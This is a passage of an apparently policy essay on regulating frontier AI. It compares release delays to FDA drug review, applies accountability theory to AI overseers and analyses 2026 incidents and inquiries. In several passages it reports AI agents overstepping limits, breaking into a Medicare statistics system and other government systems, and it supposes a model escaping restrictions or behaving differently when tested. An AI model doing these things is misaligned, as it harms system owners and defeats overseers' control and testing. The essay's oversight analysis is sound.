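where Δp is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss the catastrophe would cause, c is the cost of waiting for a month and t is the number of months.

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and three months of extra testing would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The testing would then prevent $1 billion in losses on average. If waiting costs $200 million a month, the three months cost $600 million, so the official should wait. If the testing would lower the probability by less than 0.06 points, she should let the release go ahead, because the delay would cost more than the losses it prevents on average.

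The $200 million should cover everything society loses by waiting, including benefits to users and the developer's profit, but not sales that move to a rival. It is about 7% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026. A loss of $1 trillion is roughly equivalent to 100,000 deaths at $10 million each, which is near the values US agencies use when they weigh safety rules. A pandemic could easily kill far more people. With a loss of $10 trillion, the break-even point falls to 0.006 points.

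Delaying a release makes a model safer only if somebody uses the time to find and fix faults. Suppose the release has a 0.25% chance of leading to the catastrophe, testers have an 80% chance of finding the fault that would cause it, and the developer has a 50% chance of fixing what they find. The three-month delay then lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points (0.25% × 0.8 × 0.5). If the testers were half as likely to find the fault, the delay would no longer be worthwhile.

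An official who applied the rule perfectly would still look wrong nearly every time. If each delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, she prevents about one catastrophe per 1,000 delays. Those 1,000 delays cost $600 billion and save $1 trillion, but in about 999 cases a critic could say that nothing would have happened anyway.

Nobody can currently tell a fall of 0.05 points from one of 0.1 points, so the rule can't settle a close case. It is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who both accept the $1 trillion and $200 million figures may still disagree about whether three months of testing would find anything.

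### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Economists have tried to measure the harm from both mistakes for drugs, which regulators have been able to veto for decades. Before 1962, US law gave the FDA up to 180 days to block a new drug if the manufacturer hadn't adequately shown that it was safe. Thalidomide was among the drugs it kept off the market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly asked for more evidence until European doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961. Thousands of children had been born with these defects, mostly in countries that had allowed the drug's sale.

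The thalidomide episode helped Congress pass the 1962 drug amendments, although they were originally meant to stop companies from selling expensive drugs that didn't work. The amendments required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the time limit on reviews and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. Kelsey had blocked thalidomide under the older law, so the case supports a safety veto more clearly than it supports what Congress added.

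Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated the cost of the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to 1948–62 data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of existing drugs. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

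The decline could still have been worthwhile if the missing drugs were mostly useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would abandon a useless drug within about four years. If many pre-1962 drugs had been useless, their sales would have dropped sharply as they aged, but they hardly dropped. He put the value of the missing drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year, and added about $50 million for weaker price competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the amendments saved consumers only about $140 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs, or $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing them. The net cost was comparable to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases. He thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data, meaning the veto had blocked good and bad drugs almost indiscriminately.

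A comparison with Britain suggests the same. Peltzman cites figures from William Wardell, whose 1972 paper was titled "The Drug Lag". The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. But these counts don't show how many lives the missing drugs would have saved.

There are several reasons to doubt the size of Peltzman's estimate:

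- The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. His model accounts for that fall, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data.
- One of his own checks suggests that drugs improved. The American Medical Association's reviewers questioned the value of 16 of the 80 new drugs they evaluated from 1960–62, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.
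- He mostly studied drugs with new formulas, whereas many doubtful products were combinations of old ones. When the FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962, it found roughly 1,050 ineffective.

Peltzman acknowledged that his method doesn't work for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, which is its main limitation for catastrophic risk. He left drug safety to a separate study, which he said made the net cost larger. The method also relies on buyers learning from experience, as doctors do when they stop prescribing a useless pill after a few years. An engineered pandemic doesn't allow for that kind of learning.

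### Faster reviews and one bad drug

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up drug reviews. Companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency aims to decide on most applications within a fixed time, now usually six to ten months. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt et al., 2008) estimated that the faster reviews were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and drug companies. An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt et al., 2005), expressed the gain as 180,000 to 310,000 years of life.

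To estimate the harm from faster reviews, the researchers counted the years of life lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. They attributed all of these losses to the faster reviews, which should have exaggerated the harm, and got an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 years. Philipson and Sun valued each year at $100,000 to $300,000, which put the maximum safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, and the faster reviews seemed clearly worth it.

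But the count of deaths came from a database of reports that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. For the painkiller Vioxx, the reports implied 1,349 deaths. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues compared patients' medical records and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those were fatal, at least 38,000 people died. At the 16 years of life per death that Philipson and colleagues used, Vioxx alone took more than 600,000 years of life. That is over ten times the supposed upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs, and about twice the highest estimate of what faster reviews had saved.

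This shows that one rare mistake can outweigh years of good decisions, and that an analyst with poor data on rare harms can misjudge its damage by a factor of ten. An estimate of the average benefit from releasing AI models faster would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree. The Vioxx case doesn't prove that faster reviews did more harm than good, because the FDA might have approved the drug under the old system too, and another FDA official dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model.

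The deadlines may also have caused safety problems. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline than among drugs it approved at other times. The FDA pointed out errors in their data. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, acknowledged mistakes but said that the FDA's own records also contained errors and that the conclusion held. In the revised figures, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

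That is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably. Difficult applications also tend to take longer, so drugs approved near a deadline might have been riskier however long the reviewers had. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about a fixed waiting period for AI models. A law could let the official extend the period once if she names a specific unfinished test.

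### Different thresholds for different diseases

A regulator can also reduce the harm from its mistakes by demanding less proof where a wrong refusal would do more harm. The FDA usually expects a trial to have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that has no effect. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what that threshold should be for drugs treating 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

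They assigned each mistake an amount of harm per patient. For a wrong refusal, they used the severity of the disease, calculated by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. For a wrong approval, they used the average severity of side effects from medical treatment, which was 0.07 on the same scale. They then looked for the threshold and trial size that would minimize total expected harm, including harm to patients during the trial and harm from delay.

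| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, a wrong refusal harms a patient about ten times as much as a wrong approval, so the FDA should accept far weaker evidence than it does. For prostate cancer, it should require slightly stronger evidence. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates that the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, compared with the standard 2.5%.

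These figures depend heavily on the assumed chance, before the trial, that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo set it at 50%. Raising it to 60% moves the best threshold for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. They also assumed that every drug has the same average side effects, so their model leaves out the possibility that a drug is disastrous.

The principle behind the table applies to AI better than the numbers do. An official could approve a model quickly if the worst it might do is give bad tax advice, and demand very strong evidence if it might help someone make a pathogen. She would need a separate standard for each type of danger.

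### Where AI differs from drugs

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a company has to run a minimum set of experiments and a government license depends at least partly on the results. They think a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, the harms are too poorly understood to assign them reliable probabilities, the risks can spread between people, and many actors build, adapt and run a model. They expect better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to ease some of these problems.

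The lack of an agreed trial is probably the most serious obstacle. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, and a statistician can calculate how often it will mislead. Researchers can test one AI danger in a similar way by giving a random selection of amateurs access to a model and seeing whether they do better than the others at a harmless laboratory task. But the test has to detect rare successes. If 3,000 amateurs with access tried and all failed, an official could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 1 in 1,000, which might still be too high for a model with millions of users. Few laboratories could host even 300 participants. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

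Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests have since borne out this concern. An official deciding whether to approve a model on such evidence would have little basis for choosing between the risk of a wrong approval and the risk of a wrong refusal.

A general-purpose AI model is hard to define as a product. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, and since 1962 the seller may advertise only the effects it has proved. An AI model has no such list of uses, and a customer can connect it to tools that nobody tested it with. An official who tried to approve every use would never finish. She could instead test for a few abilities that might contribute to a catastrophe, and leave the rest to ordinary product law. This would be a much narrower job than the FDA's, since she wouldn't have to decide whether the model worked well.

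Delaying a release does more harm when models are replaced quickly. A three-month delay takes up 2.5% of the sales life of a drug that sells for ten years, but half the lead of a model that a rival will overtake in six months. Evidence also goes out of date, so an approval for one version may be weak evidence about the next. However, much of what the developer loses goes to a rival. Users lose only the new model's advantage over the one they already have, and only until the release. A developer will therefore tend to overstate what society loses by waiting.

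A drug's risks also fall mostly on the people it might help. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer can reasonably accept a drug that may be toxic, which justifies the lax threshold for that disease. Most of the people an engineered pathogen would kill have not chosen to accept the risk and can't avoid it by picking another product. Thalidomide is a partial exception, since the worst injuries were to children whose mothers had taken it.

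Foreign competitors can undermine a veto on AI, a problem that hardly arises with drugs. When the FDA refuses a drug, patients in other countries may still take it, but their side effects don't spread to Americans. Kelsey could even learn from the harm done elsewhere. An American official's veto can't protect Americans from a pathogen that someone made with a foreign model. In the example of the three-month delay, suppose that half of the attackers it would have stopped could switch to a similar foreign model. The delay would then lower the probability by 0.05 points instead of 0.1, and would no longer be worthwhile.

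This is a good argument against delaying one country's models when equally dangerous ones are freely available. It is much weaker when the model under review is well ahead of the rest, because attackers have nothing comparable to switch to. A large market's rules also influence foreign firms. Peltzman noted that most new British drugs came from firms with substantial sales in the United States, so the cost of meeting American rules could stop a firm from developing a drug for either country. A foreign developer that wants American customers might likewise submit its models for review, though one that gives its weights away has less to lose by ignoring the reviewer.

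### Approval as a source of evidence

Under the delay rule, an official gets more testing by waiting, but a veto can also change how much anyone knows. Carpenter argues that approval can create confidence in a market and improve the evidence for that confidence. A doctor can't test a pill herself, and if half the pills on sale were useless, she might reasonably prescribe fewer of all of them. If she trusts the regulator, she can rely on the pills it approves. To get that approval, the manufacturer has to run expensive trials that it might otherwise skip for fear of what they would show.

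Peltzman considered the first half of this argument. He reasoned that if independent certification had been valuable enough, demand for new drugs would have risen and companies would have introduced more of them. Instead, the number of new drugs fell by more than half, and each took a smaller share of its market. Any gain in confidence was apparently too small to offset the cost of the trials. His figures capture the second half of the argument less well, because doctors went on using the knowledge from those trials for decades, including which treatments to avoid.

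For frontier AI, the evidence that approval requires may be worth more than the confidence it gives customers. Developers now choose most of their own tests, and liability gives them little reason to look for dangers whose damage they could never pay for. A developer that needed an official's approval would have to run tests that persuaded the official, and each review could improve the next. The government got something like this from the order against Fable 5, since Anthropic had to train a new filter and let officials test it. But if customers took approval to mean that a model was safe, they might monitor it less, so an official who approved models on weak tests would make a catastrophe slightly more likely.

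An official can also allow a partial release. Montazerhodjat and Lo point to proposals for staggered drug approval, in which some patients get a drug early while researchers continue to collect evidence, and the European Medicines Agency has tried a version of this. An AI developer could similarly sell a new model to vetted customers during the review. If those customers accounted for 60% of the model's value, a three-month delay would cost $240 million instead of $600 million, and it would be worth that cost if it lowered the probability by only 0.024 points.

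That calculation assumes that vetted customers add no risk. This is a fair assumption if the danger is someone seeking help with a pathogen, who would have trouble passing the vetting, but a poor one if the danger is a model that might escape its restrictions on a customer's network. The assumption also doesn't apply when a developer wants to publish its model's weights, because anyone who receives a copy can pass it on.

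## Overseers with different and conflicting demands

Even if one official weighs every delay correctly, a developer still faces demands from many other people. In October 2026, OpenAI faced questions from an Australian parliamentary committee, subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a lawsuit from eight state attorneys general, while President Trump resisted calls to slow AI down. Some scholars of public administration think overseers can make an organisation in this position less safe.

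### Four kinds of accountability

*Accountability in the Public Sector* (Romzek and Dubnick, 1987) treats accountability as the way an agency manages what others expect of it. It distinguishes four kinds by whether control comes from inside or outside the agency and how closely the controller directs the work.

- Bureaucratic accountability is close control from inside. Superiors give orders and check that subordinates follow them.
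- Legal accountability is close control from outside. A legislature or court imposes obligations and can enforce them.
- Professional accountability is loose control from inside. Managers defer to expert employees and judge them by the standards of their field.
- Political accountability is loose control from outside. The agency tries to satisfy elected officials, customers or the public, who don't direct its daily work but whose support it needs.

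All four kinds of accountability are legitimate, and public agencies commonly use several at once. Romzek and Dubnick worry that an agency doing difficult technical work may neglect professional accountability while it tries to satisfy the other kinds. Their example is NASA.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where the cold had stiffened the rubber seals. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). After NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the objection.

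According to Romzek and Dubnick, NASA relied on professional accountability in the 1960s, when headquarters largely deferred to the engineers at its field centers. After the Moon landings, NASA's budget shrank, and it needed support from Congress, the military and commercial customers. It promised them a shuttle that would fly cheaply and often. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. Managers worried more about the schedule, and technical concerns had to go through several levels of hierarchy, where any manager could decide not to pass them on.

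Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, confirms part of this in an essay on the Online Ethics Center website. He writes that everyone who spoke out against the launch went through the normal chain of command. He quotes one objector who had told his boss, but the boss didn't pursue the matter. The objector didn't think his boss owed him reasons. The engineers had to justify a delay to their managers, who didn't have to justify a launch to them. Boisjoly says he and others were later punished to varying degrees for testifying.

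The presidential commission on the accident recommended that headquarters take more direct responsibility for flights, and NASA tightened its control of the shuttle programme in November 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Tightens Shuttle Program Control*. Romzek and Dubnick warned that such reforms were as likely to worsen NASA's problems as to solve them, because they moved the agency even further from deferring to its engineers.

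In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up after a piece of foam damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The board struggled to understand how NASA had missed this trend after Challenger. It also told the White House and Congress to recognize that their own decisions had contributed to the accident. These findings fit Romzek and Dubnick's warning, but they don't establish that giving engineers more say would have saved Columbia.

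The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains Challenger differently. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) summarizes her book, which looks beyond schedule pressure to knowledge scattered among secretive groups and a culture that had grown used to unwelcome test results. The engineers were part of that culture and had accepted some damage to the seals on earlier flights. The night before the launch, they strongly suspected a problem but had little of the numerical data that NASA's engineering standards required. If Vaughan is right, deferring to engineers protects people only while the engineers still find the warning signs alarming. OpenAI's engineers misread the strange traffic in May, so they probably would not have stopped anything even with full authority to do so.

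### AI overseers of each kind

Romzek and Dubnick wrote about a public agency, but their four kinds fit AI companies reasonably well.

| Kind | Example | Can it demand an explanation? | Can it penalize? | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Not directly, as far as outsiders know | Yes |
| Legal | The FTC | Yes, with a court's help if the company refuses | Mostly through orders and lawsuits | Only by going to court |
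| Professional | Other AI safety researchers | Only informally | Only by damaging a reputation | No |
| Political | An Australian parliamentary committee | Yes, from witnesses who attend | Only through publicity, or later through a new law | No |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, combines several kinds of overseer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended break-ins, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

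Although a president signed the accord, three of its four layers are inside the company. The accord names no common auditor or test method, and the companies will meet to set the standards themselves. The government gains no right to read the audits and no power to penalize or veto. If a company ignores its auditor, the president can complain publicly, but he could do that without the accord. The board committee could still be useful, because it would give a safety team somewhere else to take concerns that the chief executive dismisses, which the Thiokol engineers didn't have.

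Professional accountability is the weakest of the four types of accountability in AI. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, a 2025 paper, describes it as accountability to peers and professional associations under shared standards. AI safety researchers have peers, but no association can revoke their right to practise.

A regulator's power to revoke licenses can protect a professional as well as threaten her. A doctor who refuses an improper order can tell the hospital that she would lose her license if she obeyed, and that any replacement would run the same risk. AI researchers have no such license, so if one refuses to approve a virus test that is too easy, her employer can find a colleague who will. Licensing would change this only if the law reserved some act for license holders, such as signing a safety case, just as only a qualified auditor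 can sign off a listed company's accounts.

A disciplinary tribunal for AI would have two problems at first. Researchers don't agree on what an adequate test is, so it would be hard to call a weak one misconduct. Also, most people qualified to judge would have worked for one of a few companies. The tribunal could begin with dishonesty, such as hiding a failed test, because judging it doesn't require agreement about methods.

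### OpenAI before an Australian committee

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized before an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney. On 18 June an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company found out in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI says the agent accessed no personal health records.

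The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that the breach might never have become known if the company had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

His fuller explanation fits Romzek and Dubnick's scheme well. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him saying that staff had seen "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Engineers habitually establish the facts first and then tell the people who run the system. Australian ministers had a political expectation that a foreign company whose software enters a government health database would tell the government immediately. OpenAI made the opposite mistake to NASA,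 where political demands had crowded out professional judgement, so more deference to engineers would not have helped.

The committee could not fine OpenAI or stop it from releasing a model. It also couldn't easily make someone living abroad attend, and Sam Altman declined to appear. But Kwon said the company now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, and that an alarm sounds if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. He offered as evidence an incident from the week before the hearing, when an agent broke into another system and OpenAI told the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

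OpenAI had made these changes before Kwon testified, so the hearing itself can't have caused them. The expectation of having to explain itself may have contributed, as may the lawsuits and the prime minister's public criticism. The Australian government was also considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which gave the company a reason to look cooperative. The hearing did get an executive to explain why the warning came late, which a fine alone would not have done.

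### The FTC inquiry

The FTC can demand more than the committee could. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. They cover the recent safety incidents and the companies' safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, reports that the agency also plans to seek testimony from top executives.

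An executive can decline an invitation from a foreign parliament, but if a company ignores an FTC subpoena, the agency can ask a judge to enforce it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct, often for 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order could let federal officials monitor a developer's safety practices for years without any new law.

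The inquiry, however, concerns consumer protection, which is an awkward basis for regulating catastrophic risk. The FTC would have an obvious case against a company that falsely told customers its agents stayed in a sealed environment. The danger that a model helps a stranger make a pathogen has much less to do with what the company told its customers.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, faces conflicting expectations because he also belongs to the White House's new AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. He could be investigating a company while promoting its industry.

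### Koppell's five meanings and the case of ICANN

A company can satisfy one overseer and disappoint another because the two overseers mean different things by "accountable". *Pathologies of Accountability* (Koppell, 2005) distinguishes five meanings of the word. In the example of the Monday release, an overseer would ask a different question under each meaning.

| Meaning | The general question | The question about Monday's release |
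|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Did the organisation reveal the facts? | Did the company publish its virus test results? |
| Liability | Did it face consequences? | Will it pay if the model does harm? |
| Controllability | Did it do what those in charge of it wanted? | Did it hold the model back when officials asked? |
| Responsibility | Did it follow the rules? | Did it keep to the law and its own framework? |
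| Responsiveness | Did it meet people's needs and demands? | Did customers get the model they wanted, or the public the caution it wanted? |

Koppell argues that an organisation performs worse when people hold it to conflicting meanings of accountability, a problem he calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". Such an organisation may try to be accountable in every sense at once, or switch from one sense to another, and end up satisfying nobody.

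ICANN, the private nonprofit that runs the internet's address directory, began work in 1998 under an agreement with the US Commerce Department. Governments, companies that sold addresses, trademark owners and ordinary users all expected it to answer to them. In 2000 ICANN let internet users around the world elect five of its directors, but it abandoned the elections in 2002. *The End of the Experiment* (Palfrey, 2004) treats the elections as a failed attempt at global internet democracy. Responding to those voters could easily have displeased the Commerce Department, which could have ended the agreement.

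*ICANN, Inc*, a 2009 paper from the Internet Governance Project, suggests a nearly opposite diagnosis, that the usual forms of accountability did not apply to ICANN at all. The public had many chances to take part and comment, but the paper argues that three successive reforms show how participation can displace accountability. On this view, ICANN had too few overseers with real power.

Bovens instead objects that Koppell's meanings are too broad to test. Responsiveness, for example, is more a standard for judging conduct than a way of describing it. Koppell's list still helps explain why two overseers disagree. But anyone who diagnoses the disorder in a company should be able to identify two demands the company could not meet together and some damage that resulted.

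### Duplicated paperwork and real conflicts

One course of action can satisfy most of the legal demands on frontier developers. A company that meets the 72-hour deadline for incident reports in New York and Illinois can comply in California by sending the same report there. It can also write one framework for all three states, in as much detail as New York requires. The clerical cost of the duplicated paperwork is trivial for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

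Investigating incidents costs far more than reporting them. OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for possible incidents, according to Information Age. It would have to do much of this search even for a single overseer, and reporting the results to a second would add very little to the cost.

The time of a few experts is harder to share. If only five people at a company understand how an agent escaped, and six overseers each want three days with each of them, every expert loses 18 working days that they could have spent repairing the fault. The overseers also ask different questions. The Australians wanted to know why the warning came late, the FTC wants the marketing material, and the European Commission asked about effects in the EU. The overseers could reduce the burden by agreeing on one factual report and then asking only about what it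 leaves out.

Genuine conflicts are rarer. The order against Fable 5, which barred foreigners from using the model without US permission, came close to creating one. If the order had still been in force in August, when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, and the Commission had asked to test the model, Anthropic would have had to break either US or European law unless it obtained a US license. The US government had lifted the order by then, but a similar one could create the same conflict at any time. The two governments could prevent this by exempting official evaluators from export controls in advance.

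Privacy and monitoring can conflict too, and the FTC is asking about both. An Anthropic executive told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for break-ins. A developer that searched its customers' conversations as thoroughly would catch more misuse, but it might break its privacy promises to innocent customers. Better paperwork can't resolve this conflict, so legislators would have to decide how much privacy to give up.

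The conflict over speed most resembles NASA's. Trump regards AI as vital to national interests and has resisted calls to slow it down, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said that AI was developing "too fast". No law requires a developer to release a model quickly. But it needs the administration's goodwill, much as NASA needed support from Congress, and its managers may come to treat a launch date as a promise.

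Even so, there is little evidence that conflicting overseers caused the failures of 2026. The first signs of trouble appeared in May, and OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare site in June, before most of the inquiries began. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to write its own standard for voluntary notification, and would welcome a legal duty because it would set "clear expectations". On this issue the company had too few demands to meet, which is closer to the 2009 diagnosis of ICANN than to Koppell's.

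The disorder could still develop, particularly in Congress. Australia has a single multiparty committee on AI, with 12 members. But in the US House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a single AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. The same executives may therefore have to explain the same break-ins to several committees in separate hearings.

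### Overlap as insurance

Overlapping overseers can also catch one another's mistakes. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government, which reformers usually treat as waste, makes it more reliable, just as a second braking system makes a car safer. For example, China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did. In AI, if the FTC was lenient with a company for political reasons, state attorneys general could still sue under state law, unless Congress had overridden it.

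Several overseers can back each other up only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's boosters had two rubber seals so that one could hold if the other failed, but the cold stiffened both. Similarly, overseers who all read the same misleading report will probably miss the same danger.

Suppose a company's safety report has a 50% chance of mentioning a particular fault, and an official who reads about the fault has a 30% chance of realizing how serious it is. Four officials reading the report independently would have a 38% chance of catching the fault (0.5 × (1 − 0.7^4) ≈ 0.38). A fifth reader would raise that to only 42%, and no number of readers could raise it above 50%. If the fifth official instead ran her own tests, with the same 30% chance of finding the fault, the overall chance of catching it would be 57%. An embedded evaluator or a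 government tester therefore adds more than another office that receives the report.

Even independent reviewers of the same report may be less careful when they know about one another, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. An office that knows four others receive the same incident report may assume one of them will follow it up. One remedy is to name a lead office for each incident and require it to answer the report in writing, even if the others don't respond.

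Giving several overseers a veto is much more burdensome than letting several overseers ask questions. If four officials each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe model, and the company needed approval from all four, it would be wrongly refused about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34). A legislature could let many offices question a developer but give only one the power to withhold approval. The public would then depend heavily on that office, so it would make sense to let a second office issue a temporary stop order if the first ignored a serious warning.

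## Explanation, penalty and veto tested on five routes to catastrophe

How much an official's powers would help depends on how the catastrophe happens. Suppose that Larkfield, the company with the Monday release, answers to one official who can question it, fine it afterwards and block a model's release. Larkfield could still contribute to mass deaths through an honest mistake, a hidden test result, a race with its rivals, an accident before release or the publication of a model's weights.

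### An honest mistake

Larkfield's staff use multiple-choice questions to test whether the model can help an amateur culture a virus. The model does badly, and they sincerely conclude that it is safe. But the questions do not test whether it can work out why an experiment has failed, which it is very good at.

A duty to explain could reveal this on Thursday if Larkfield has to describe its method as well as its result, and a virologist reads the description before Monday. The duty would work better if it applied months earlier, before the staff had committed to the test.

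The threat of a penalty has little effect on people who think they have done nothing wrong, and the state laws excuse reasonable mistakes made in good faith. A fine for skipping a specified, harder test would be more useful. Larkfield might run that test only to avoid the fine, but it would still discover the danger.

An official with a veto who reads the same file will probably approve the model for the same reason Larkfield's staff did. Unless she has a better test or knows something they don't, her review mostly adds delay.

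### A hidden test result

Suppose Larkfield does run the harder test, the model gives amateurs real help, and two executives hide the result. They know what they are doing, so the threat of a penalty can influence their decision. But the penalty has to outweigh what they gain from the launch, even after they allow for the chance that nobody finds out.

A duty to explain forces a dishonest AI developer to put a false statement in writing, even though it will not make the developer honest. A prosecutor can use that statement to prove the lie, and the employee who ran the test knows exactly which sentence is false.

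A veto could make concealment more likely, because an honest bad result might block a company's launch rather than just embarrass it, as it might if the company only had to file a report. The official therefore needs to see the raw test records or run her own tests, backed by heavy penalties for false filings.

Fisheries regulators have had a similar problem. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) reports that inspectors in England could check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. The quota system relied on fishermen to report their own catches, and they under-reported extensively. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, but test results are easier to hide than catches.

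Employees can help inspectors find dangers. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how regulators get companies to comply, draws on Braithwaite's observation of inspections at coal mines and nursing homes. Managers would take an inspector aside and point out a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix. Friendly inspectors learned more than those who behaved like police. But people also talked because they feared punishment themselves, so they would have had less reason to talk to an agency that never punished anyone.

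### A race that nobody stops

In the next case, Larkfield and four rivals all expect their next models to be dangerous, and say so. Suppose each company that goes ahead adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $100 billion. By waiting, Larkfield would cut its own expected loss by $1 billion but lose $5 billion in business to its rivals. It therefore goes ahead, and the others do the same.

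When all five race, they mostly take customers from one another and gain nothing overall. Each also faces roughly a 5% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $5 billion. All five would be better off if someone stopped them all.

More explanation would hardly change the companies' decisions, because they already agree about the danger, though it might persuade legislators to act. A penalty would have to apply to every company and cost each more than its $4 billion net gain from going ahead. Baldwin and Black point out that competition often drives companies' behaviour far more than regulators do.

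A national veto can hold back every developer in the country at once, but none abroad. If three of the five companies are American and the official stops them, the chance of catastrophe falls from 5% to 2%. The public is much safer, though 2% is still an alarming risk. The three companies are worse off than in the race, since each still has an expected loss of $2 billion and also gives up $5 billion in business to foreign rivals, so they would have good reason to lobby against the veto.

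Stopping the other two would take an agreement between governments. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called for a slower pace, considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely. He also says a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have checked each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect their missile sites. A training run is probably harder to inspect than a missile site. Governments are also poorly prepared for the simpler task of warning one another. The World Internet Conference found that gaps were particularly evident in how countries exchange information about AI risks.

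### Harm before release

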